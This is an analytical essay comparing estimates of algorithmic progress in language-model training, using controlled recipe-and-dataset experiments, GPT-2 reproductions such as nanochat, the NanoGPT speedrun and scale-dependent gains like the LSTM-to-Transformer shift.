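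The headline comparisons in *DataComp-LM* are less well controlled, because they set the new models against Meta's, which differ in training settings as well as data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. It scored 31.8 on the average of all 53 tasks, against Llama 2's 34.1. So the dataset's compute saving is more than sevenfold when measured by MMLU, but less than sevenfold when measured by the 53-task average.

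Improvements to data can also interfere with each other. Developers often add curated sources such as Wikipedia, books and code to their web text. Li and colleagues found that this raised the Core score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, an older and lightly filtered dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was DCLM-Baseline. Multiplying the separately measured gains from the two improvements would have wrongly predicted that adding curated sources to DCLM-Baseline would raise the score.

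### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

Anson Ho of Epoch AI is suspicious of estimates that show fast algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer recipe about a million times as efficient. But their algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a large gain.

In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that measures how much of the gain over almost the same period came instead from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser and settings without the data. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily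 filtered selection from a crawl of the whole web. Pairing every recipe with every dataset gives 49 combinations.

They trained models at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the number of parameters, and so the number of tokens, to find the best balance between the two for each combination. Every run used the same tokeniser, context length and batch size. They tuned the learning rate at five pairings of model size and data, then fitted a formula to set it elsewhere. They didn't do this for OLMo 2, because its developers had published suitable values.

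To compare models trained on different text, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. Each point on their curves of score against compute averages at least three runs with different random seeds. They trained the full grid of 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with only one run per combination.

| What changes from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier over six years | Multiplier per year (one standard deviation) |
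|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Dataset only | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

The researchers report all of these figures except the 15, which is 1.57 compounded over six years.

Better data saved more than three times as much compute as better model recipes did. The factor of 12 for data is similar to the roughly tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to DCLM-Baseline, although the two figures come from different baselines and tests. It is well above the factor of 3 that they had allowed for data.

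The trend isn't smooth. The Pile, a dataset that mixes web text with patents, legal opinions, code and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because few of those sources help with everyday multiple-choice questions. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. This may be due to noise in the benchmark score, since the GPT-NeoX recipe did better at smaller budgets and had a lower loss on a common dataset. The researchers had to extrapolate to get multipliers for both the Pile and GPT-NeoX. They expect the real uncertainty about the model recipes to exceed their error bars, because they could tune only a limited number of settings.

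The choice of benchmark may have added to the noise. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, an unfinished analysis by the developers of a related open model, found that changing the dataset affected scores on the OLMES tasks much less than scores on Li and colleagues' Core tasks. Such a weak effect would make a multiplier harder to measure. It wouldn't bias the multiplier if extra compute has an equally weak effect on the scores, since the multiplier compares the effect of changing the dataset with the effect of adding compute.

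### Fifteenfold or forty-four-fold

The separate gains multiply to about 44 (12.0 × 3.7), about three times the measured joint gain. The error bars are too narrow to explain the difference. The top of the joint range compounds to about 20 over six years, which is still below the roughly 26 that comes from multiplying the bottoms of the two separate ranges.

Yet the researchers also conclude that the gains from models and data are mostly independent. They fitted the scores in the grid as an average plus one effect for the model recipe and one for the dataset, and this sum accounted for 88% of the variation. Both findings can be true, because effects that add in score don't necessarily multiply in compute.

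The two would be the same if scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, as the conversion from index scores assumes. Write m for the points that a new model recipe adds and d for the points that a new dataset adds:

score = k ln F + m + d

The separate multipliers are then exp(m/k) and exp(d/k), and the joint multiplier is their product, exp((m + d)/k). On a straight line, additive scores would have given a joint multiplier of 44.

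The multipliers of separate improvements may not multiply together when the plot of score against log compute is curved. Suppose a new recipe and a new dataset each add 3 points, and the baseline's score falls by 3 points when its compute is cut tenfold. Each improvement then has a multiplier of 10. Together they add 6 points, so the joint multiplier depends on how much further the baseline's compute must be cut to lose another 3. If the curve is steeper at low budgets, a further threefold cut might be enough, which would make the joint multiplier 30 instead of 100. If the curve flattens, as it does when models are close to guessing, the joint multiplier is above 100.

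A bend may be only part of the explanation. The 88% describes all 49 cells, while the joint multiplier depends on two corners of the grid, the oldest pairing and the newest. The remaining 12% contains noise and real interactions, and could have a large effect in one corner. The researchers also fitted the sum at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but quote the separate gains at 10¹⁹. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

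An index score measures a finished model, so the offset b already reflects how well the model's parts work together. But if someone checks a yearly rate by multiplying the savings from known improvements, the total will usually be too high, judging by these experiments.

### Beside the index-derived rates

Over six years, the published yearly rates compound to a far larger gain than the one measured in the experiment. The last column gives the fold error, taking the experiment's joint gain of 15 as the known value.

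| Yearly rate | Source | Over six years | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Language-modelling loss, 2012–2023 | 729× | 49 |
| 6× | ECI | about 47,000× | 3,100 |

Taken at face value, this would be the largest discrepancy so far. On the index, a gain of 1.57-fold a year corresponds to 0.168 × ln 1.57, or about 0.08 points a year, compared with the 0.297 that Ho and colleagues found.

But the comparison is unequal, because many changes to model recipes since 2019 exist to keep large training runs stable or make them affordable, and these do little for models as small as the ones in the experiment. Its top budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much compute.

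The advantage of better data could grow or shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering may help it more than it would help a large one. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens were enough for every well-balanced run in the experiment, but at several times the budget a model would have to read the same text repeatedly. The larger modern datasets would then gain an advantage that these runs couldn't show. Li and colleagues found that, across ten ways of selecting data, scores at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A good dataset at small scale therefore tends to be a good one at larger scale, but this is only weak evidence about whether the multiplier stays the same.

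The experiment also leaves out much of what the index counts. It has no instruction-following or reasoning training, no synthetic data and no mixture-of-experts models, and because all its models share a tokeniser, it can't measure gains from better tokenisers. Its tests are easy questions in English prose, so they capture little of the gain from developers' work on mathematics and code data. It uses one public recipe and one public dataset for each year, while the frontier of the index consists largely of companies' models trained on undisclosed data.

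Rough estimates exist for some of these omissions. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for mixture-of-experts and tokenisers would raise the joint gain from 15-fold to about 50-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI has estimated that the early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. Including that gain brings the total to about 500-fold over six years, or 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the gains in this way probably overstates the total, which is still more than 90 times smaller than 47,000.

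The dates explain part of the remaining difference. Ho and colleagues fitted their rate mainly to models from 2023 onwards, so compounding it from 2019 extends it further than they claimed. Their rate implies a 74-fold gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If reasoning training contributed a factor of 10, the rest of the recipe contributed a factor of only 7.4, or about 2.3-fold a year. That is still faster than the experiment's 1.57-fold, but larger scale and better private data could account for the small difference.

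The older, threefold rate is harder to reconcile with the experiment because it excludes post-training, so gains from reasoning can't explain the difference. But its uncertainty is very wide. After updating the data, Anson Ho gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year, which just includes the experiment's 1.57.

Models like these allow a more direct test. The benchmarks behind Ho and colleagues' index include easy ones such as HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, on which even small models can beat guessing. Someone who ran the 49 models on enough of these benchmarks could place each model on the index, convert the score differences into compute, and compare the results with multipliers measured from the training runs.

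## Old models retrained with newer methods

A reproduction is a new training run meant to match an existing model's performance and show what that requires. The target score stays fixed, but nearly everything else can change, including the training text, architecture, number of parameters, chips and software. As with released models of equal score, the comparison doesn't need a slope. People who reproduce models also tend to publish their code and logs, so the compute of the new run is often known almost exactly, though the compute of the original may not be.

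Most of the evidence concerns GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Money, time and operations

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has reproduced the largest GPT-2 twice. In July 2024, a run with llm.c, his training program written mostly in C, took 24 hours on eight H100 chips and cost $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). In January 2026, a run with his newer project, nanochat, took 3.04 hours on the same kind of machine and cost about $73. OpenAI's original run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, according to Karpathy's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026), and cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

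The target for nanochat is GPT-2's score on Core, the average over 22 tasks that Li and colleagues devised to compare datasets. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, and the January model scored 0.2585.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | llm.c (2024) | nanochat (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 |
| Time | 168 hours | 24 hours | 3.04 hours |
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | 8 H100 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 0.9 to 4.0 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |

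Only the last row is relevant to a compute equivalent, because the other rows can improve while the number of operations stays the same. For example, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that Karpathy's first llm.c project trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes on eight A100 chips. The same recipe takes 45 minutes on eight H100s because these newer chips are twice as fast.

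Software can have the same effect. For nanochat's second record, in February 2026, Karpathy switched most of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which H100s process faster. According to the project's documentation, copied on Mintlify, the model then learns slightly less from each training step, but each step takes much less time. The run finished in 2.91 hours, although the switch made training slightly less efficient per FLOP.

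### The saving in FLOP

Nanochat's compute can be estimated from its running time of 3.04 hours on eight H100s. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the eight could perform 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time. At a utilisation of 40% to 50%, the run would have used 3.5 to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The utilisation doesn't have to be guessed here, because the training program logged a total of 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 50% of the peak.

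GPT-2's compute is the less certain figure in the comparison, because the number of passes through its training text is uncertain. Karpathy believes that the model saw about 100 billion tokens in all, a little under ten passes. The table also includes earlier guesses of 12, 20 and 42 passes. Karpathy reports only the saving in cost, so the last two columns come from dividing the estimates of GPT-2's compute by nanochat's logged total.

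| Assumption about GPT-2 | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | Nanochat's saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 21× | 1.5× |
| 12 passes | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 28× | 1.6× |
| 20 passes | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 44× | 1.7× |
| 42 passes | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 92× | 1.9× |

The saving in FLOP is between 21-fold and 92-fold, much less than the 600-fold saving in money. The yearly rate is less uncertain than the total because it is the seventh root of the total, and taking the root shrinks the error.

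Most of the reduction in compute comes from training on less text. Nanochat trained for 16,704 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 8.8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the lowest figure for GPT-2. Each token also took a little over half as many operations as it did for GPT-2, because the new model is smaller.

OpenAI's hardware gives a rough check on the range. The price of $8 an hour matches a Cloud TPU v3 device, which has a peak speed of about 420 trillion FLOP a second. Over 168 hours, 32 of these devices could have performed at most 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The four estimates would then correspond to utilisations of 11%, 15%, 23% and 49%, all of which are possible. If OpenAI's engineers reached the 30% to 50% that is typical of large runs, the higher estimates are closer to the truth. However, each device contains four chips, and Karpathy wrote of 32 "chips". If he meant single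 chips, the maximum falls to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which rules out 42 passes and makes even 20 implausible.

One Retro Transformer researcher prefers 10 passes, partly because 20 would imply that llm.c used its chips less efficiently than OpenAI did in 2019. But that calculation uses an H100 peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which NVIDIA quotes for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip half of the entries. Ordinary training doesn't get that benefit, so its peak is 989 trillion. At that peak, 20 passes would mean that llm.c used its chips almost twice as efficiently as OpenAI did, which is entirely believable, so the efficiency argument doesn't rule out 20 passes.

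### A match on one measure

A reproduction matches the old model only on the measure its developer chose. Thomas found this by training several models in the style of the smallest GPT-2. Each had 163 million parameters and was trained on about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. Three of them had a lower loss than OpenAI's model on held-out FineWeb text (3.42, 3.42 and 3.48 against 3.50).

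By the rule of thumb, each of these runs took about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training OpenAI's small model, which has 124 million parameters, took 31 to 110 times as much compute if it made 12 to 42 passes through the training text. That looks like a compute saving about as large as nanochat's.

Thomas then briefly trained all the models to follow instructions and had GPT-5.5 grade their answers out of 100. OpenAI's small model scored 26.7, while the three models that had beaten it on loss scored 19.3, 14.7 and 12.9. OpenAI's model also needed fewer passes through the instruction data. Thomas later found a bug in this test, and fixing it reordered Thomas's own models but left OpenAI's ahead.

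The newer models match GPT-2 with a small fraction of its compute on only one of the two measures. The loss test also favoured Thomas's models, because they had trained on text from the same source as the test text. Thomas suspects that OpenAI's model benefited from its long training on far more data than people now consider optimal for its size. Better source text may also have helped. If long training does help with later instruction, some of the compute that a reproduction "saves" had produced a benefit that the target score doesn't measure.

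Nanochat's target, passing GPT-2 on Core, is broader than loss on one kind of text. But a developer who stops training as soon as a model reaches that target has no reason to spend compute on GPT-2 abilities that Core doesn't measure.

### Set against the index-derived rates

If the yearly rates had held for the seven years from GPT-2 to nanochat, the saving would have been far larger than the known saving. This comparison does not appear in the sources for the rates. The fold errors in the table are calculated from a known saving of between 21-fold and 92-fold.

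| Yearly rate | Source | Over seven years | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× | ECI method, slope fitted to all models together | 1,000× | 11 to 50 |
| 3× | Language-modelling loss | 2,200× | 24 to 100 |
| 6× | ECI method, average slope of the Llama families | 280,000× | 3,000 to 13,000 |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell sixfold a year, a model as good as GPT-2 would now need about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 14 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which Nanochat's eight chips perform in one to four seconds.

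The miss is large, but GPT-2 is an unfair test of the sixfold rate because it predates the main data, which start in 2023. Ho and colleagues explain in an appendix that they had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, and that the method needs many models with overlapping benchmark results to be reliable. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the rate can't be extended backwards.

A result in the same appendix may help explain why. When Ho and colleagues put the earlier models back in, the frontier score rose by 0.42 a year instead of 0.55. They don't convert this into a compute saving, but a rough conversion is possible. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would account for 0.27 of the 0.42 at their average slope, leaving 0.15 for better recipes. That is a saving of about 2.4-fold a year, or 500-fold over seven years. This is still at least five times too high, whereas the earlier estimate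 was too high by a factor of thousands.

Some of the rates are also uncertain enough to be consistent with the reproductions. The 95% interval for the 2.7-fold rate runs from 1.1-fold to 6.5-fold a year, which includes the reproductions' range of 1.5-fold to 1.9-fold.

The two methods also count different gains. Core is measured straight after pre-training, so nanochat's score leaves out the gains from instruction and reasoning training, which helped raise the index after 2023. But a reproduction should exaggerate the saving in other ways. Karpathy and his contributors knew the target in advance, could try as often as they liked, and stopped as soon as they reached it. OpenAI wasn't trying to reach any particular score efficiently, and Core didn't exist yet. The measured saving is still so modest that sixfold a year is hard to believe for models of this size.

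It also agrees rather well with the controlled experiment on yearly recipes and datasets, which found a 1.57-fold gain per year at similar compute.

### Dividing up the 600-fold saving

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses nanochat as a sanity check on a broader argument that most claims of rapid algorithmic progress are exaggerated. He suggests that the saving in cost might break down as follows:

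| Source of the saving | Factor | Reduces FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimisers | 5 | Yes |
| Optimisations for particular hardware | 2.5 | No |
| Better data | 8 | Yes |

The four factors multiply to 600. The last column follows from his definitions, and by that reading he attributes a 40-fold saving in FLOP to algorithms and data, which is in the middle of the range calculated above.

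Byrnes acknowledges that this split is rough. He has no experience training language models, wrote the post quickly, and didn't check the split in detail. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Epoch AI estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 6.3 over seven years.

The published prices support that factor. An H100 at $3 an hour offers about 6.3 times as many operations per dollar, at peak speed, as a TPU v3 device did at $8. Dividing 600 by 6.3 leaves a factor of about 95, which combines better use of the chips with needing fewer operations. The total doesn't determine how much each contributed. If GPT-2's run had 11% utilisation, better use of the chips accounts for a factor of 4.5 and the saving in FLOP is 21-fold. If it had 49%, better use of the chips accounts for nothing and the saving is 92-fold.

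A commenter on an earlier version of the post cited evidence on this point from published training runs. Utilisation was 30% for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM in 2019 (on a single chip), 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Across these and two other runs, it varied by less than a factor of two in six years. Byrnes had suggested that optimisations might be worth as much as a factor of 20. The revised post argues that engineers work hard on optimisations just to keep utilisation steady as clusters grow, and that the gains are limited anyway because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

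If OpenAI's run reached Megatron-LM's 30% hardware utilization, training GPT-2 took about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, 56 times as much as nanochat. The compute required would still have fallen by less than 1.8-fold a year.

The commenter also thought that Byrnes gave too little credit to learning algorithms. The evidence included scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. Gopher, a model family that DeepMind described in 2021, matches the HellaSwag scores of two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or synthetic data, and nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains the gap. The commenter took this as a sign that many small improvements, missed by ablation studies, combine into a large multiplier.

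It would be a strange kind of progress, though, that put the older models ahead.

Differences in training data may explain the gap just as well, since Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books as the set both other families used. The comparison supports Whitfill's point about released models, that developers whose methods look similar on paper can differ tenfold in efficiency, better than it supports a trend over time.

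In the revised post, Byrnes raised his estimate of all learning-algorithm improvements since 2018, other than the Transformer, from 3–5x to about 10x.

His factor of 8 for data is the hardest to check. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the January nanochat model on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Nanochat's leaderboard contains one later change of dataset. In March 2026 the time to reach GPT-2's score fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, which the entry in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) attributes to a switch to ClimbMix, an NVIDIA dataset. That is a factor of 1.37 from data in a month, if nothing else changed and the chips ran at the same speed. Ten days later the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, after two entries labelled "autoresearch", apparently an automated search for improvements. These are savings in time, and the leaderboard doesn't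 list the matching FLOP.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of nanochat's improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that has run since 2024. Contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out FineWeb text in the least time, using eight H100s. In the main track, the model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contest started from Karpathy's llm.c reproduction of that GPT-2 model.

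The contest fixes the data and the approximate size of the model, so it isolates improvements to the rest of the training method. According to a copy of the project's description on Trendshift, the record run took 3 minutes and used 0.73 billion training tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens for llm.c. Time fell 15-fold and tokens about 14-fold. Because the model's size stayed nearly constant, FLOP must have fallen by about as much as tokens did, so almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations.

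The researcher who prefers ten passes for GPT-2 reached the same conclusion in 2026 after examining each record. Two AI systems, Claude and Codex, estimated each record's tokens and FLOP from its log. Improvements that save time without saving FLOP contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the life of the contest, possibly because llm.c was already well optimised when it began. Architecture changes contributed the most, although this result depends on which single category Claude chose for each record, and many records combined several changes.

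The researcher estimates that the contest has cut the FLOP needed by roughly 30-fold in total, or 1.61-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Contestants made these gains in about two years, but the researcher spreads them over seven, judging that the starting recipe was essentially that of 2019. Over two years, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year. Seven years is the more sensible choice because contestants could use methods that others had spent years developing, but it is still a judgement.

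The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues imply an average gain of 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 at about this scale, close to the speedrun's rate. This agreement is partly luck, as the researcher half admits. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the ablations account for a total gain of only 2.85-fold, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.8-fold.

Adding better data raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The extra factor of ten comes from the HellaSwag benchmark, on which Karpathy's small reproduction matched the smallest GPT-2 after fewer than 10 billion tokens, compared with the 100 billion that the researcher assumes OpenAI used. For the largest GPT-2, the same reasoning gives only a threefold or fourfold gain. Much of the gain from data may not be due to better text, because OpenAI's models were trained on the same pages repeatedly, while the reproductions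 mostly used each page once. The researcher estimates the gain from quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, at about twofold to fourfold, well below Byrnes's factor of 8.

The 300-fold figure is hard to reconcile with nanochat's 21-fold saving, which also assumes 100 billion tokens and already includes better data. Multiplying gains from separate comparisons probably inflates the larger figure, as it did in the ablations. Some of the contest's gains may also not carry over to larger models. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some winning methods probably won't, and the researcher worries about tricks, such as finely tuned learning rates, that work only at one size.

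Karpathy's two reproductions of the largest GPT-2 allow a check because both trained on FineWeb-Edu. Training FLOP fell about sevenfold between llm.c in 2024 and nanochat in January 2026, a much smaller drop than in the speedrun. The check is rough because llm.c has no published Core score and may have finished above or below GPT-2's level. Nanochat also accepts only changes that work at every model size, which would exclude the most specialised tricks.

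Some evidence points the other way. The speedrun's medium track, which starts from a 350-million-parameter model, and loss curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model both show gains only slightly smaller than the main track's.

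## Whether a compute multiplier is the same at every scale

A single compute multiplier is accurate at every scale only if a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The speedrun's savings shrank only slightly on models a few times larger, but frontier training runs are many thousands of times larger still.

In the formula C = k ln F + b, a better recipe is assumed to raise the offset b without changing the slope k. On a plot of score against log compute, the new recipe's line runs parallel to the old one, and the horizontal distance between them, which gives the multiplier, is the same everywhere. If the new recipe also has a steeper slope, the lines spread apart and the multiplier grows with compute.

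Suppose the old recipe has a slope of 0.15, the new one has a slope of 0.20, and both reach the same score, S, at 10²⁰ FLOP:

old recipe: C = S + 0.15 ln(F/10²⁰)  
new recipe: C = S + 0.20 ln(F/10²⁰)

If F is the new recipe's compute, the old recipe needs (F/10²⁰)^(0.20/0.15 − 1) times as much to reach the same score.

| Compute with the new recipe | Compute the old recipe needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
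| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 10²² | 4.6 × 10²² | 4.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 22 |
| 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ | 100 |

A multiplier measured at 10²² FLOP would be too low by a factor of 22 if applied at 10²⁶ FLOP. The new recipe is worse below 10²⁰ FLOP, so someone who tested it only at that scale would reject it.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The main experimental evidence for changing slopes comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trained Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained every model on 40 tokens of web text per parameter and searched for the best learning rate separately for each architecture. By the rule of thumb, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM about 1 × 10¹⁷.

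They fitted the best results for each architecture with a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × F^(−α)

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could remove, and α measures how quickly the rest falls as compute grows.

| Architecture | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer (older components) | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a lower loss. The algebra is the same as in the example above, with exponents in place of slopes, so the multiplier grows as F^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

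The 29-fold figure already seems to be extrapolated beyond the LSTM runs. Based on the fitted line, an LSTM would need roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, about ten times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested barely affected the exponent. The Retro and modern Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and so do Transformers trained with the older optimiser SGD and with AdamW. This supports using a single multiplier across scales, at least when both recipes are for Transformers, but small differences in the exponent add up over a wide range of compute. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would raise the multiplier about 1.7-fold over five orders of magnitude of compute.

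### Splitting compute between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent gain in their analysis comes from a better choice of model size. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on parameters. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Developers had been roughly following the earlier advice. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Google's PaLM on about 1.4.

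Gundlach and colleagues didn't train models to measure this gain. They calculated it from the Chinchilla formula for loss, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

At 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The best split under the formula is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. The predicted losses are 2.23 and 2.14, and a model with the better split would reach 2.23 with 3.4 times less compute. The same calculation at other scales, using their published equations, gives the following multipliers:

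| Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two rules agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so experiments at that scale would show no benefit from switching. At larger scales, following Kaplan's rule results in too little training text for the model.

In their 2024 paper on language-modelling loss, Ho and colleagues calculated this gain differently. They found the lowest loss that Kaplan's own law predicts at each compute budget, then calculated the compute needed to match that loss under the Chinchilla law. They got 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2, which agrees well with the table, but only fourfold at the scale of PaLM (about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), where the equations that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 26-fold. So two reasonable calculations differ by a factor of six at large scale, even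 for a well-documented change that requires no new architecture.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000-fold. They extrapolated their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical training budget in 2023, to see whether gains that grow with scale could explain the difference.

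| Change | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain they treat as constant | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

That leaves a factor of 6.5 to explain. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, and commentary written before the November 2026 revision often uses that figure.

The total leaves out data and tokenisers. Including them at their small-scale values, 3-fold and 1.6-fold, would bring the total to about 16,000 and nearly close the gap. That assumes the gains multiply in full and are the same at every scale, and the paper's experiments call both assumptions into question.

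The 22,000-fold target is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues give that figure for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues give it for 2012 to 2023. If the compute needed had halved every eight months for the full eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold and the unexplained factor would be 28 instead of 6.5. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, warn that it ignores scale dependence, and say that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

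The total also depends on the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues take their compute frontier from the trend for notable models in general. The largest models used far more, and GPT-3 had already used about 24 times as much in 2020. At GPT-3's compute, the same fitted lines would give a total of about 9,500, leaving a factor of only 2.3.

A more serious problem is that the two papers differ on where the gain came from. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46, or about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain to the step from the LSTM to the Transformer. Part of the reason is that the 2024 estimate assumes Transformers and older networks improve with compute at the same rate, so it can't detect a gain that grows much with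 scale. When Ho and colleagues tried models in which the scaling exponents could change, they predicted the held-out data about as well as with their preferred model. The historical data therefore can't show whether progress shifted the scaling curve or changed its slope.

Scale dependence can produce a total of the right size. But getting within a factor of 6.5 is not strong confirmation, because the target, the dates and the compute level can all be chosen so freely.

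### Extending the lines beyond the experiments

Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because it uses runs at around 10¹⁷ FLOP or less to infer gains at about five orders of magnitude more compute. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. If a modern recipe at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. That is more than 400 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment, and more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

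The statistical error in the exponents is only 0.001 at most, but Gundlach and colleagues consider tuning and the choice of data more important sources of error. They varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The low end is 45 times smaller than the historical estimate, and the high end is above it.

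The LSTMs may also have been scaled up less well than the Transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes could raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used a single LSTM layer at every size. They checked that two layers did worse throughout the range they tested, but that is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger. On the other hand, their models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer text.

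The Transformer's exponent also varies between studies. Other researchers using the same tokeniser and slightly different data found values from 0.092 to 0.106, close to 0.093, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokeniser and dataset. The 3,360-fold total combines the measured exponents with a Kaplan-to-Chinchilla step based on Hoffmann's much steeper curve.

There is one rough external check at an intermediate scale. An earlier study of translation models by Hernandez and Brown, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model with 61 times less compute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gap of about 91-fold at the compute of the original Transformer in the first version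 of their paper. The tasks differ, and the older translation model wasn't the tuned LSTM used in the experiment. But the two figures are close enough to suggest that the gap does reach several tens, as the fitted lines imply for scales slightly beyond the experiments, though they can't support a gap in the hundreds or thousands.

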